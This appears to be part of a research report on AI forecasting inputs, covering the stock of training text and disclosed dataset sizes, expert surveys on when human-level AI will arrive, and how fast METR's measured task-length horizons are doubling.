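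Before using a conditional range as an input to another model, a modeler has to account for the chance that its premise is false. Suppose a modeler gives the premise a 30% chance of holding. If it holds, the 2022 range implies a 95% chance of exhaustion before late 2025. If it fails, the modeler thinks the chance is 10%. The overall chance is 0.3 × 95% + 0.7 × 10%, or about 36%. Using the published 90% range directly would treat the premise as certain.

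Much of the public discussion treated the shortage as certain. Fortune (2024) described the earlier forecast as a 2026 cutoff for high-quality text, and the Stanford headlines put it at the end of 2024. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of both versions, still called the shortage a serious bottleneck in June 2024, because developers who hit the limit could no longer scale up their models efficiently. But he and the rest of the group expected the search for other sources of data to succeed.

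### Training sets up to 2026

The sizes that developers disclose have hardly grown since the spring of 2025. These are total training tokens, including repeats.

| Model | Developer | Date | Trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 15.6 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | April 2025 | about 40 |
| Qwen 3 | Alibaba | May 2025 | 36 |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu AI | February 2026 | 28.5 |
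| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | June 2026 | more than 32 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | Microsoft | June 2026 | 30 |

DeepSeek's figure comes from its technical report, *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the sizes for their leading models, so the true maximum may be higher.

If datasets had grown steadily from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to 300 trillion in 2028, the largest would have held about 70 to 90 trillion by the middle of 2026. The largest disclosed dataset is about half that size.

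Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives the most detailed account of a training set. The company had 29.2 trillion tokens after removing duplicates and trained on 30 trillion, but it did not use each token exactly once.

| Kind of text | Unique tokens (trillions) | Tokens used in training (trillions) | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 7.4 | 16.4 | 2.2 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2.2 |
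| Mathematics | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.3 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| PDFs from the web | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Other web text | 8.1 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Other languages | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |

Without the other languages, the collection holds about 21 trillion tokens, or 17 trillion words. The conversion is rough because code has fewer words per token than prose. Seventeen trillion words is the top of the 2022 range for all the high-quality text in the world, and one company had gathered that much after its own filtering.

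Microsoft AI left at least 12 trillion tokens of its collection unused but trained its model on the mathematics more than five times, because it had too little of the text it most wanted. The 2022 study was therefore right that developers value some text much more than the rest, but by 2026 the scarce kinds were mathematics and code instead of books and news.

The same report is a reason for caution about the allowance for reuse in the 300 trillion. Microsoft AI never used a dataset more than eight times. In one experiment it trained two models of the same size on about 20 trillion tokens each, one on a mixture heavy in science text and the other on a mixture heavy in code. The model trained on the science mixture was ahead on a science test early in training, as smaller experiments had predicted, but the other model overtook it about halfway through. The company suspects the cause was two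 sources of good but repetitive science text, which made up 11.8% of the first mixture and 0.3% of the second. If repetition does more harm in larger runs, the factor of two to five may be too high at the scale where developers would need it. The evidence is mixed, though, because FineWeb's developers found that removing all duplicates made their results worse.

Access also limits the stock. Microsoft AI's crawler obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner states what automated programs may collect, and the company excludes sites that the US government lists as notorious for piracy. It also buys data under license. Epoch AI's stock consists of public text, and a company that follows such rules can use only part of it. At the growth in demand that the revised paper implies, though, losing half of the stock would bring full use forward by only about eleven months.

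In its 2022 study, the group said that synthetic data, meaning text written by a model, could make the stock practically infinite, but it was unsure how useful such text would be. In 2024 it thought synthetic data reliably helped only in narrow fields such as mathematics and coding. Quach describes an experiment in which a model trained repeatedly on such text got worse, until a conversation about a church's architecture turned into a list of jackrabbits. Developers have since found uses for it. NVIDIA released a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens based on Common Crawl, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic, and the American company Arcee trained its Trinity Large model on 17 trillion tokens, of which more than 8 trillion were synthetic. Microsoft AI used no synthetic data before reinforcement learning and tried to remove AI-written text from what it collected. Since some training tokens are synthetic,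 the disclosed totals overstate how much human text developers have used.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, also reduces the need for text. The model attempts problems and learns from feedback on its attempts. This requires problems with answers that a program or person can check, but much less new text. Microsoft AI reports that its model kept improving over thousands of reinforcement learning steps. The disclosed datasets stopped growing at about the time developers were moving computation into this stage. That shift may be part of the reason, but the companies could also have been short of text they thought worth adding.

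The 2024 forecast that the stock will be fully used between 2026 and 2032 has not failed, though 2026 now looks too early. Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens are 13% of the central estimate of the stock, 300 trillion, and 40% of its lower limit, so no disclosed run has come near full use. If the largest dataset doubles every year from 40 trillion in mid-2026, it will reach 300 trillion in 2029. At the slower rate of 69% a year, it will do so in 2030, which is also within the range. If datasets instead stay near their present size, most of the stock will still be unused after 2032, and the range will have been too early as an unconditional forecast. But the forecast also assumed that datasets would keep growing, and if that growth ended in 2025, this condition has failed as well.

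## Expert surveys on when human-level AI will arrive

Forecasters can measure spending, chip prices, algorithms and text, or they can skip these inputs and ask experts for a date. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences four times since 2016. In the first survey, the researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do everything people do by 2061. In the fourth, the date was 2042. No such machine exists yet, so nobody can say which date is closer, but the change is far larger than the surveys' sampling error.

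### From three answers to one date

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) explains how AI Impacts' 2023 survey estimated when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They consider whether such machines could exist, not whether anyone would use them, and assume that nothing seriously disrupts science in the meantime.

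Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them see the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and fill in how many years each will take. The other half see 10, 20 and 40 years and fill in the probabilities. (Other milestones usually have 50 years in place of 40. The 40 was a mistake in an early survey, and AI Impacts has kept it so that the answers stay comparable.)

AI Impacts then fits a curve to each person's three points. The curve is a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable numbers and climbs from 0% toward 100%. AI Impacts averages everyone's curves year by year, and the headline date is the year the average reaches 50%. AI Impacts treats an answer of "never" as 100 million years, so the average includes people who don't expect HLMI at all.

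An invented example with three respondents shows what the averaging does.

| | Chance by 2040 | Chance by 2060 | Chance by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent A | 90% | 99% | 100% |
| Respondent B | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Respondent C | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Mean | 38% | 53% | 70% |
| Median | 20% | 50% | 90% |

In 2040 the mean is nearly double the median because A is so confident. In 2100 it is lower than the median because C's estimate is low. The mean and median reach 50% in almost the same year, but the mean spreads the probability over a much longer period.

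Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the same pattern when he reanalysed the 2023 answers. He first tested how well the curves fit. A gamma curve can pass exactly through two points but generally not three, and he judged more than 15% of the fits extremely poor. For one respondent who put 90% on arrival within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. But replacing the gamma curves with more flexible ones that pass through all three points hardly changed the average.

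Using the median instead of the mean made a larger difference, though he has "very low" confidence that it is an improvement. He chose it mainly because it gives the same result whether he takes the median of the probabilities or of the years. The alternatives have worse problems. Taking the geometric mean of the odds, a standard method, breaks down when people answer exactly 0% or 100%, as many did. Averaging the years gives implausible results. When respondents were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that all occupations could be automated, a related question, their mean answer was 784,000 and their median was 70.

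AI Impacts asks some respondents about HLMI and others about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. Adamczewski thinks these are two versions of one question, so his biggest change was to combine them in a single curve with equal weight.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
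| All tasks (HLMI), gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

AI Impacts published a 50% year of 2116 for the occupations question, slightly later than Adamczewski got when he reran its method. When he keeps the two questions separate, his method and the original give very similar 50% years, so nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073 comes from merging the questions.

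The averaging matters most at the early end. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that in the 2016 survey, the median respondent who received fixed probabilities gave full automation a 10% chance within 50 years, or by 2066. The average curve reaches 10% in 2036, thirty years earlier. The average also includes people who received fixed years, but they tend to give later dates, so they can't explain the gap. The average is earlier because a minority expected automation soon. Anyone who uses the average's 10% year as the early end of a range is mostly using that minority's opinion.

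### The four surveys

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The 2024 figures below come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), published by the Hungarian business site Portfolio.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% year for HLMI (years ahead) | 50% year for all occupations (years ahead) |
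|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 (45) | 2138 (122) |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 (38) | 2164 (142) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 (24) | 2116 (93) |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 (18) | 2098 (74) |

Only some respondents answered each question. The HLMI questions received 259 answers in 2016, 461 in 2022 and 1,714 in 2023. The 2024 survey received 2,052 replies, and AI Impacts removed those from people it had invited by mistake.

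Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 survey, which was the original figure. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* put a 50% chance of human-level AI 37 years away. AI Impacts later changed its code and cleaned the data differently, and the date moved to 2060.

Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, or 37%, and the wait for full automation of occupations fell from 142 years to 93, or 35%. The forecast dates moved 13 years earlier for HLMI and 48 years earlier for occupations. Between 2023 and 2024, the waits fell by 25% and 20%, respectively. Respondents to both questions seem to have cut their waiting times by a similar proportion, which removes more years from a longer wait.

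Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025 in the 2016 survey, by 2029 in the 2022 survey and by 2027 in the 2023 survey. The 2016 survey's 10% date was two years earlier than the 2023 survey's, even though its 50% date was 14 years later.

The dates have also moved later at times. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median date was about 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and 2075 for a 90% chance. The survey had different respondents from the others and defined the term differently, so the comparison is loose. Still, across the surveys, the date went from the 2040s to 2061 and back to the 2040s in a little over ten years.

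### What could count as a miss

Whether human-level AI has arrived depends on the definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 poll by the news site Cybernews, in which 22.3% of a small sample of 103 researchers said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. The AI Impacts definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is much harder to meet, because it requires machines to do every task, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. HLMI has clearly not arrived.

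A new survey's results can be compared with two ranges from an earlier survey. The first is the 95% interval that AI Impacts gives for its average curve, which is a range for the average forecast, found by repeatedly resampling the respondents. The second is the curve itself, which gives a range for when human-level AI will arrive.

We can estimate the width of the first range from the 2023 answers. For a date twenty years away, the middle 70% of respondents gave probabilities between 4% and 75%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points. With 461 answers, as in 2022, the standard error of the average is 34 / √461, or 1.6 points, so a 95% interval extends about 3 points either way. Near its middle, the average curve rises by roughly one point a year, so the 2022 date was uncertain by three or four years. The table uses the same rough method for the other surveys.

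| Later survey | Its 50% year | Earlier 50% year (rough 95% interval) | Chance of HLMI by the later date, on the earlier curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2061 (2056 to 2066) | just under 50% |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2060 (2056 to 2064) | about a third |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2047 (2045 to 2049) | about 40% |

The 2023 and 2024 dates both lie outside the earlier interval for the average, so sampling error can't explain them and the researchers' opinions did change. This doesn't show that the earlier opinion was badly calibrated, because the interval never allowed for researchers changing their minds.

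All three later dates are well inside the earlier curves, but that is a very easy test to pass. The 2023 curve reaches 20% in 2031 and 80% in 2110, so almost any date this century from a later survey would fall between them. Adamczewski points out that the 95% interval for the average, which looks narrow on a chart, could mislead casual readers. A band containing 95% of the individual respondents' curves would cover almost the whole chart.

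A better test is the direction of the changes. Forecasters who use evidence well should change their dates when they learn something new, but they shouldn't be able to predict that the change will be toward earlier dates. If they could, they should have moved their dates already. The absence of HLMI is also evidence, and it should move dates later. Someone who kept the 2016 curve, with its 10% chance by 2025, and learned only that HLMI had not arrived by then would have to move the 50% date from 2061 to at least 2066. The 2024 respondents gave a 50% date 24 years earlier than that.

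This makes the revision larger than the published dates suggest, but it isn't strong evidence that the experts' forecasts are always too late. The 2022 change was only one year, about the size of the effect of a change in the code. There were effectively two revisions, and two revisions go in the same direction half the time by chance. They may also have shared a cause.

The first point on any of these curves that could be tested was the 2016 survey's 10% chance of HLMI by 2025. HLMI did not arrive by then, an outcome that had a 90% chance under that forecast. The next is the 2023 survey's 10% chance by 2027.

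### Milestones that came early

The researchers also forecast narrower achievements, and some of those dates can be checked. The 2023 survey covered 39 tasks, with about 250 answers for each. Respondents estimated when a task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year if it chose to. A public demonstration therefore gives only the latest possible date for feasibility, since the task may have been feasible up to a year earlier.

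Two of the 2016 forecasts were clearly too late. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* forecast a 50% chance that by 2026 AI could write a high-school essay worth a good grade. Language models could do this by 2023. The paper also forecast a 50% chance that by about 2050 AI could match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on a past Putnam paper. By 2023, survey respondents had already moved the Putnam date to 2033 or earlier.

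The 2023 respondents gave at least even odds to AI reaching each of three milestones by 2028: building a payment-processing website from scratch, downloading and fine-tuning a language model by itself, and writing a song indistinguishable from a popular musician's. Coding agents could do the first two by 2026, which is only slightly early. If forecasts are good, half of all milestones should arrive before their even-odds dates. Only the Putnam forecast looks like a real failure, though some other milestones have come late.

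The dates furthest away have the most room for large errors.

| Task, in the 2023 survey | Even odds after | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Replicate a high-quality machine learning paper | 12 years | 2035 |
| Install the wiring in a new house | 17 years | 2040 |
| Research and write such a paper | 19 years | 2042 |
| Prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals | 22 years | 2045 |
| Solve a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics | 27 years | 2050 |

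If AI produced a verified solution in the 2020s to one of the famous unsolved problems, it would be more than twenty years early. Experts are very divided on these problems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI at least an 81% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions, by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30% or less.

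Oddly, the list's date for solving a long-standing mathematics problem, 2050, is three years after its date for HLMI. The dates could be consistent, because HLMI only has to beat human workers, who haven't solved the problem either. The gap could also mean that people who think about one concrete task give later dates than people who think about all tasks at once.

### Why the dates moved

The most obvious explanation is that AI got visibly better. Grace and colleagues list ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude among the events in the fourteen months between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The timing fits, and so does the smaller change from 2016 to 2022, when the HLMI date moved by only a year.

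But GPT-3 came out in 2020, two years before the 2022 survey, and had already shown much of what was coming. If researchers had been following the technology closely, some of the 13-year change should have appeared in that survey. They seem to have responded more to products that everyone could use than to the trend that led to them. The fourteen months also included two widely signed open letters about the dangers of AI and the first serious moves toward regulation, which could have changed opinion without providing much evidence of how fast the technology was improving.

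Respondents' forecasts of when HLMI would arrive changed between surveys, but their forecasts of what would follow hardly did. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, they gave a median 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would do so within thirty years. If general excitement had caused the change in timing, it would probably have changed these answers too.

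Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less than the HLMI date. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. This is partly because a task forecast to be eight years away can't move 13 years earlier. But about a third of the tasks moved later in a year of rapid progress, which would be surprising if researchers had carefully updated a detailed picture of what AI could do.

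Respondents also said how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with half as much of each input. They thought halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress least. But the price of computing fell fairly steadily through these years, so it can't explain the sudden 13-year change in forecasts, which came from researchers changing their view of what the inputs could produce.

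#### The people who answered

In 2022 AI Impacts contacted authors from two conferences, and in 2023 it contacted authors from six publication venues. Grace and colleagues checked whether this change affected the results and found that the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two had very similar opinions to the whole sample.

Where respondents had studied made a bigger difference. Those who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. Even if none of the 2022 respondents and all of the 2023 respondents had been educated in Asia, that change would explain only 11 of the 13 years. The actual change in the sample was certainly much smaller.

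Low response rates are a more general worry. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 85% of those contacted did not reply, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys like this may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts kept its invitations vague to reduce this effect, and it offered everyone $50 after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted. Their lower participation probably had little effect on the forecast dates, since neither citations nor years in the field significantly affected the HLMI forecasts.

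AI Impacts thinks the 2024 survey probably under-represents staff at the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences it draws respondents from. If those staff expect HLMI sooner, as their leaders usually do, a fuller sample would have given a date earlier than 2042.

#### The wording

Forecasts for full automation of occupations fell 77 years after those for HLMI in the 2016 survey, 104 years after in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. But an occupation is made up of tasks, so anyone who thinks machines can do every task should presumably also think they can do every occupation. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI.

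Grace and colleagues don't know why the two questions get different answers. Only the HLMI question tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who answer about occupations also first consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they think would be among the last to be automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, the category that includes their own work. Thinking through particular jobs may make full automation seem further off. They may also have been thinking about when employers would adopt the machines, even though the question tells them not to.

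Different people answered the two questions, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. But AI Impacts chose the groups at random, so their real opinions should be about the same. Since their answers conflict, at least one of the two dates must depend heavily on how the question is asked.

Whether a question fixes the years or the probabilities also has a large effect. In 2023, the 50% date was 17 years away among respondents given probabilities and 34 years away among those given years. This 17-year gap is larger than the change in the HLMI date between any two consecutive surveys. AI Impacts does not know which version is more accurate and gives them equal weight.

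Neither effect explains the changes over time, because AI Impacts asks almost the same questions in the same way each time. Both the HLMI and the occupation dates moved earlier in 2023 and again in 2024. Even the half of the 2023 respondents who gave later dates expected a wait of 34 years, which was shorter than the combined 2022 sample expected. But because of the wording effects, the dates themselves are much less certain than the direction in which they moved. A modeler who uses 2047 as an input is choosing one of two dates 69 years apart, often without knowing it. Adamczewski looked at seven papers that cited the 2023 dates, and six gave only the HLMI date.

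He recommends never reducing the survey to the year its forecast reaches 50%. His shortest summary is that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103. As an input to a forecasting model, that range represents the survey more accurately than a single year, but it still leaves out how much the experts disagree. The middle half of their estimates for the chance of full automation being feasible by 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

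### The 2026 expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the XPT, now repeatedly surveys the same panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the April and May 2026 wave, in which panelists forecast when AGI would arrive. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. AGI counts as having arrived once more than half of the panelists agree that it has.

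The median expert gave an 80% chance that human-level AI will arrive before 2100. Assuming it does, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The AI Impacts date does not depend on that assumption, because the average includes people who expect HLMI never to arrive. To compare the two dates, we have to convert the panel's figure. If the chance of AGI before 2100 is 80%, the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 50 / 80, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the panel's 50% and 75% points, so the year is about 2057. This is 15 years later than the 2042 date from the AI Impacts survey, which is more than a year older than the panel's forecast.

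This is surprising, because the panel's definition is easier to meet in several ways. It leaves out physical work, lets the system fail at a tenth of the tasks and allows it to cost more than a person. HLMI requires machines to beat human workers at everything, including physical work such as plumbing, and to do it more cheaply. The panel's definition is still demanding, since the system has to beat very good professionals in every non-physical occupation at once, and a majority of the panel has to agree that it has done so, which might take some years. But if the two groups had the same opinions, the panel should have given the earlier date.

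The panel and the AI Impacts respondents may be different kinds of people. The panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as computer scientists, and its members forecast regularly. According to Portfolio, the median expert on the panel expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. The two surveys' results may also differ because the institute reports medians of individual answers, while AI Impacts averages whole curves.

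Unlike the AI Impacts surveys, the panel can show whether the same individuals changed their minds. In both mid-2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 is a technology of the century. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most forecasts barely changed, though about 15% of participants raised theirs by more than one point and 11% lowered theirs by as much. The panel has no earlier AGI date to compare with 2050, so only a later wave can show whether its members' AGI forecasts have changed.

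The panel's median forecast was that, by the end of 2026, AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours 80% of the time. A model reached 3.1 hours before the survey had closed. That alone doesn't justify moving the 2050 date earlier, since the two questions are so far apart. Neither the panel nor the AI Impacts respondents have a track record on when AGI will arrive, because those forecasts can't be checked yet.

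## Benchmark scores and the length of tasks AI can do

A forecast of next year's test score can be checked soon, unlike a predicted date for human-level AI. In the early 2020s, forecasters gave probabilities for such scores, and AI systems mostly scored higher than forecast. Some newer forecasting models use measured capability as an input. They estimate how fast the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling, then extend the trend. The recent doubling time is well below the range for the long-run trend, but the tasks used to measure it are too easy for the newest AI systems.

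### Scores on fixed tests

In August 2021, the research group of Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, started a forecasting contest on the platform Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four tests by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Two of the tests were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams from high-school to professional level. The other two tested whether a system could recognize what happens in short videos and classify images that someone had altered to fool it.

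| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Against the 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | above |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | above |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% | inside |
| Altered images | 70.4% | 66.6% | inside |

If four 90% ranges are well calibrated and independent, two or more outcomes will fall outside their ranges about 5% of the time. These ranges were not fully independent, since better language models raised both the MATH and MMLU scores.

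The best MATH score in 2021 was 6.9%, and the forecasters expected it to reach 52% in 2025, with a range of roughly 40% to 60%. Google's Minerva scored within that range in 2022, three years early. Google published the result on the day the 2022 question closed, so a deadline one day earlier would have excluded it. But the forecast for 2025 was also far too low, because by then models scored above 97% on a 500-question subset of MATH.

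Weaknesses in the contest could explain some of this. The average payout was about $20 per question, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. Steinhardt therefore also paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, which could give distributions of any width. Minerva's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

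Forecasters did better in the second year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and the results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU. The Hypermind forecasters' new range contained the MATH result, but GPT-4's MMLU score was far outside their distribution. The MATH result depended on a rule against calculators. The best score that followed the rule was 69.6%, while a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% soon after the deadline.

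### What a low probability adds

The XPT included questions on some of the same tests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcome. QuALITY tests comprehension of long passages. The last row is for an AI system performing at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

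| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A 90% range leaves a 5% chance of a result above its upper limit. If these figures are the chances of a result at least as good as the actual one, only the Olympiad result would have exceeded the superforecasters' range, and no result would have exceeded the experts'. Both groups would therefore look fairly well calibrated if judged by how many results exceeded their ranges.

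The probabilities lead to a different conclusion, because all four results were better than the superforecasters expected. By Fisher's method, a standard way to combine such probabilities, a well-calibrated forecaster would have less than a 1% chance of doing as badly as the superforecasters did on four independent questions. The chance of doing as badly as the experts did is about 13%, which is unremarkable. The questions were not independent, so the evidence against the superforecasters is weaker than it would be if they were. The Olympiad question was also about a date, and on such questions, errors show up sooner if the event happens earlier than forecast.

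Some superforecasters also seem to have used old information, as they did for chip prices. In the tournament's first stage, around July 2022, the group's 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%, barely above the score Minerva had just reached. The group later raised that estimate.

In a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, forecasters underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated growth in computing, according to Open Philanthropy.

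Across the 38 XPT questions that had resolved, individual forecasters did worse than a simple program that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat the program. The comparison favors the program, since many questions were about things that change slowly or rare events that didn't happen. Even so, extending a trend is a reasonable way to forecast capability if there is a good trend to extend.

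### Task length as an input

Test scores make a poor trend because they stop at 100%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed a measure without a built-in ceiling. They work at METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities of AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. It then has each AI model attempt the same tasks several times and fits a curve:

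chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the chance is 80%. With β at 0.86, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of two hours. This fivefold gap was typical in 2025. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) pointed out that it equals a little over two doublings, or about 14 months of progress at the rate METR had found.

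A two-hour horizon is a measure of task difficulty, not of how long a model can work alone, since models usually finish much faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length instead of being 50% for each. On tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

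The AI Futures Project bases its requirement for an automated coder on the length of tasks AI can do, because it considers benchmark trends better evidence than comparisons with the brain. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), it extends METR's trend and guesses how long a time horizon an automated coder would need. It adjusts the trend down for a possible slowdown in the growth of computing and staff, and up for AI's help with AI research. It also expects each doubling to be easier than the last, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon.

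The forecast date depends heavily on the doubling time. Suppose an automated coder needs a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year, and the trend starts from Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon METR put at 320 minutes in January 2026. Reaching 2,000 hours would take about 8.6 doublings, or 4.6 years at one doubling every 196 days, 3.1 years at 131 days, and 2.1 years at 89 days. The starting level matters less, as in the models based on computation. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes, and at 131 days per doubling, moving from one end of it to the other shifts the date by about nine months.

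### How fast the horizon doubles

All three doubling times come from METR (2026), which refitted the trend in January 2026 after enlarging its set of tasks from 170 to 228.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

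Kwa and colleagues reported that the length of tasks AI can do had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and said that growth might have sped up since 2024. An earlier version of their paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found little change, with the rate for 2023 to 2025 within 11% of the rate for the whole period. By July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gave doubling times of about four months for software since 2024, and two to six months for several other fields, including mathematics contests and science questions.

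Most people now use four months as the doubling time for task length, sometimes carelessly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), for example, attributes that figure to METR's original plot, which showed seven months.

Task horizons have grown clearly faster than the paper's seven-month doubling time would predict, at least by the central estimate. METR (2026), in a January post on the limits of the measure, put growth in the nine months after the paper at about sixfold, which is a doubling about every 106 days. Doubling every seven months would have given a factor of 2.4, and even doubling every 162 days, the fast end of the long-run range, would have given only 3.2. Some of the excess may be measurement error, since at the low end of its interval Opus 4.5 had a horizon only 2.8 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading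 model when the paper came out.

Some forecasters had assumed much faster growth. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's April 2025 scenario, includes a line on which each doubling takes less time than the last. Soon after GPT-5 scored 25 minutes, a commenter on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) read that line as implying an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025.

The intervals around the doubling times are narrower than a forecaster needs. METR calculates them by repeatedly resampling its tasks, so they show how much the estimate would vary with a different set of similar tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of the software business, extends the same trend but resamples the AI models instead, so its bands leave out the uncertainty about tasks. Neither method allows for a change in the trend. A modeler who takes 162 to 223 days as the range for future growth is treating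 the range for a past average as a forecast, as happened with spending.

Estimates for existing models can also change when the test tasks change. When METR switched to a new set of tasks, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. These changes made the trend steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. METR considers the new set better but acknowledges that it measures a slightly different trend.

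### The March correction and the 16-hour limit

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting (METR 2026). The fit had included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve a little too flat. A strong model passes nearly all the short tasks, and a flatter curve through those successes takes longer to fall to 50%. The penalty therefore lengthened the estimated horizons of strong models, and it shortened those of weak models, which fail most tasks. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

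A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling. At 89 days per doubling, two years include just over eight doublings, so removing a third of one from the end lengthens the doubling time only to about 93 days. The correction affects the estimated length of tasks a model can do today much more than the estimated growth rate.

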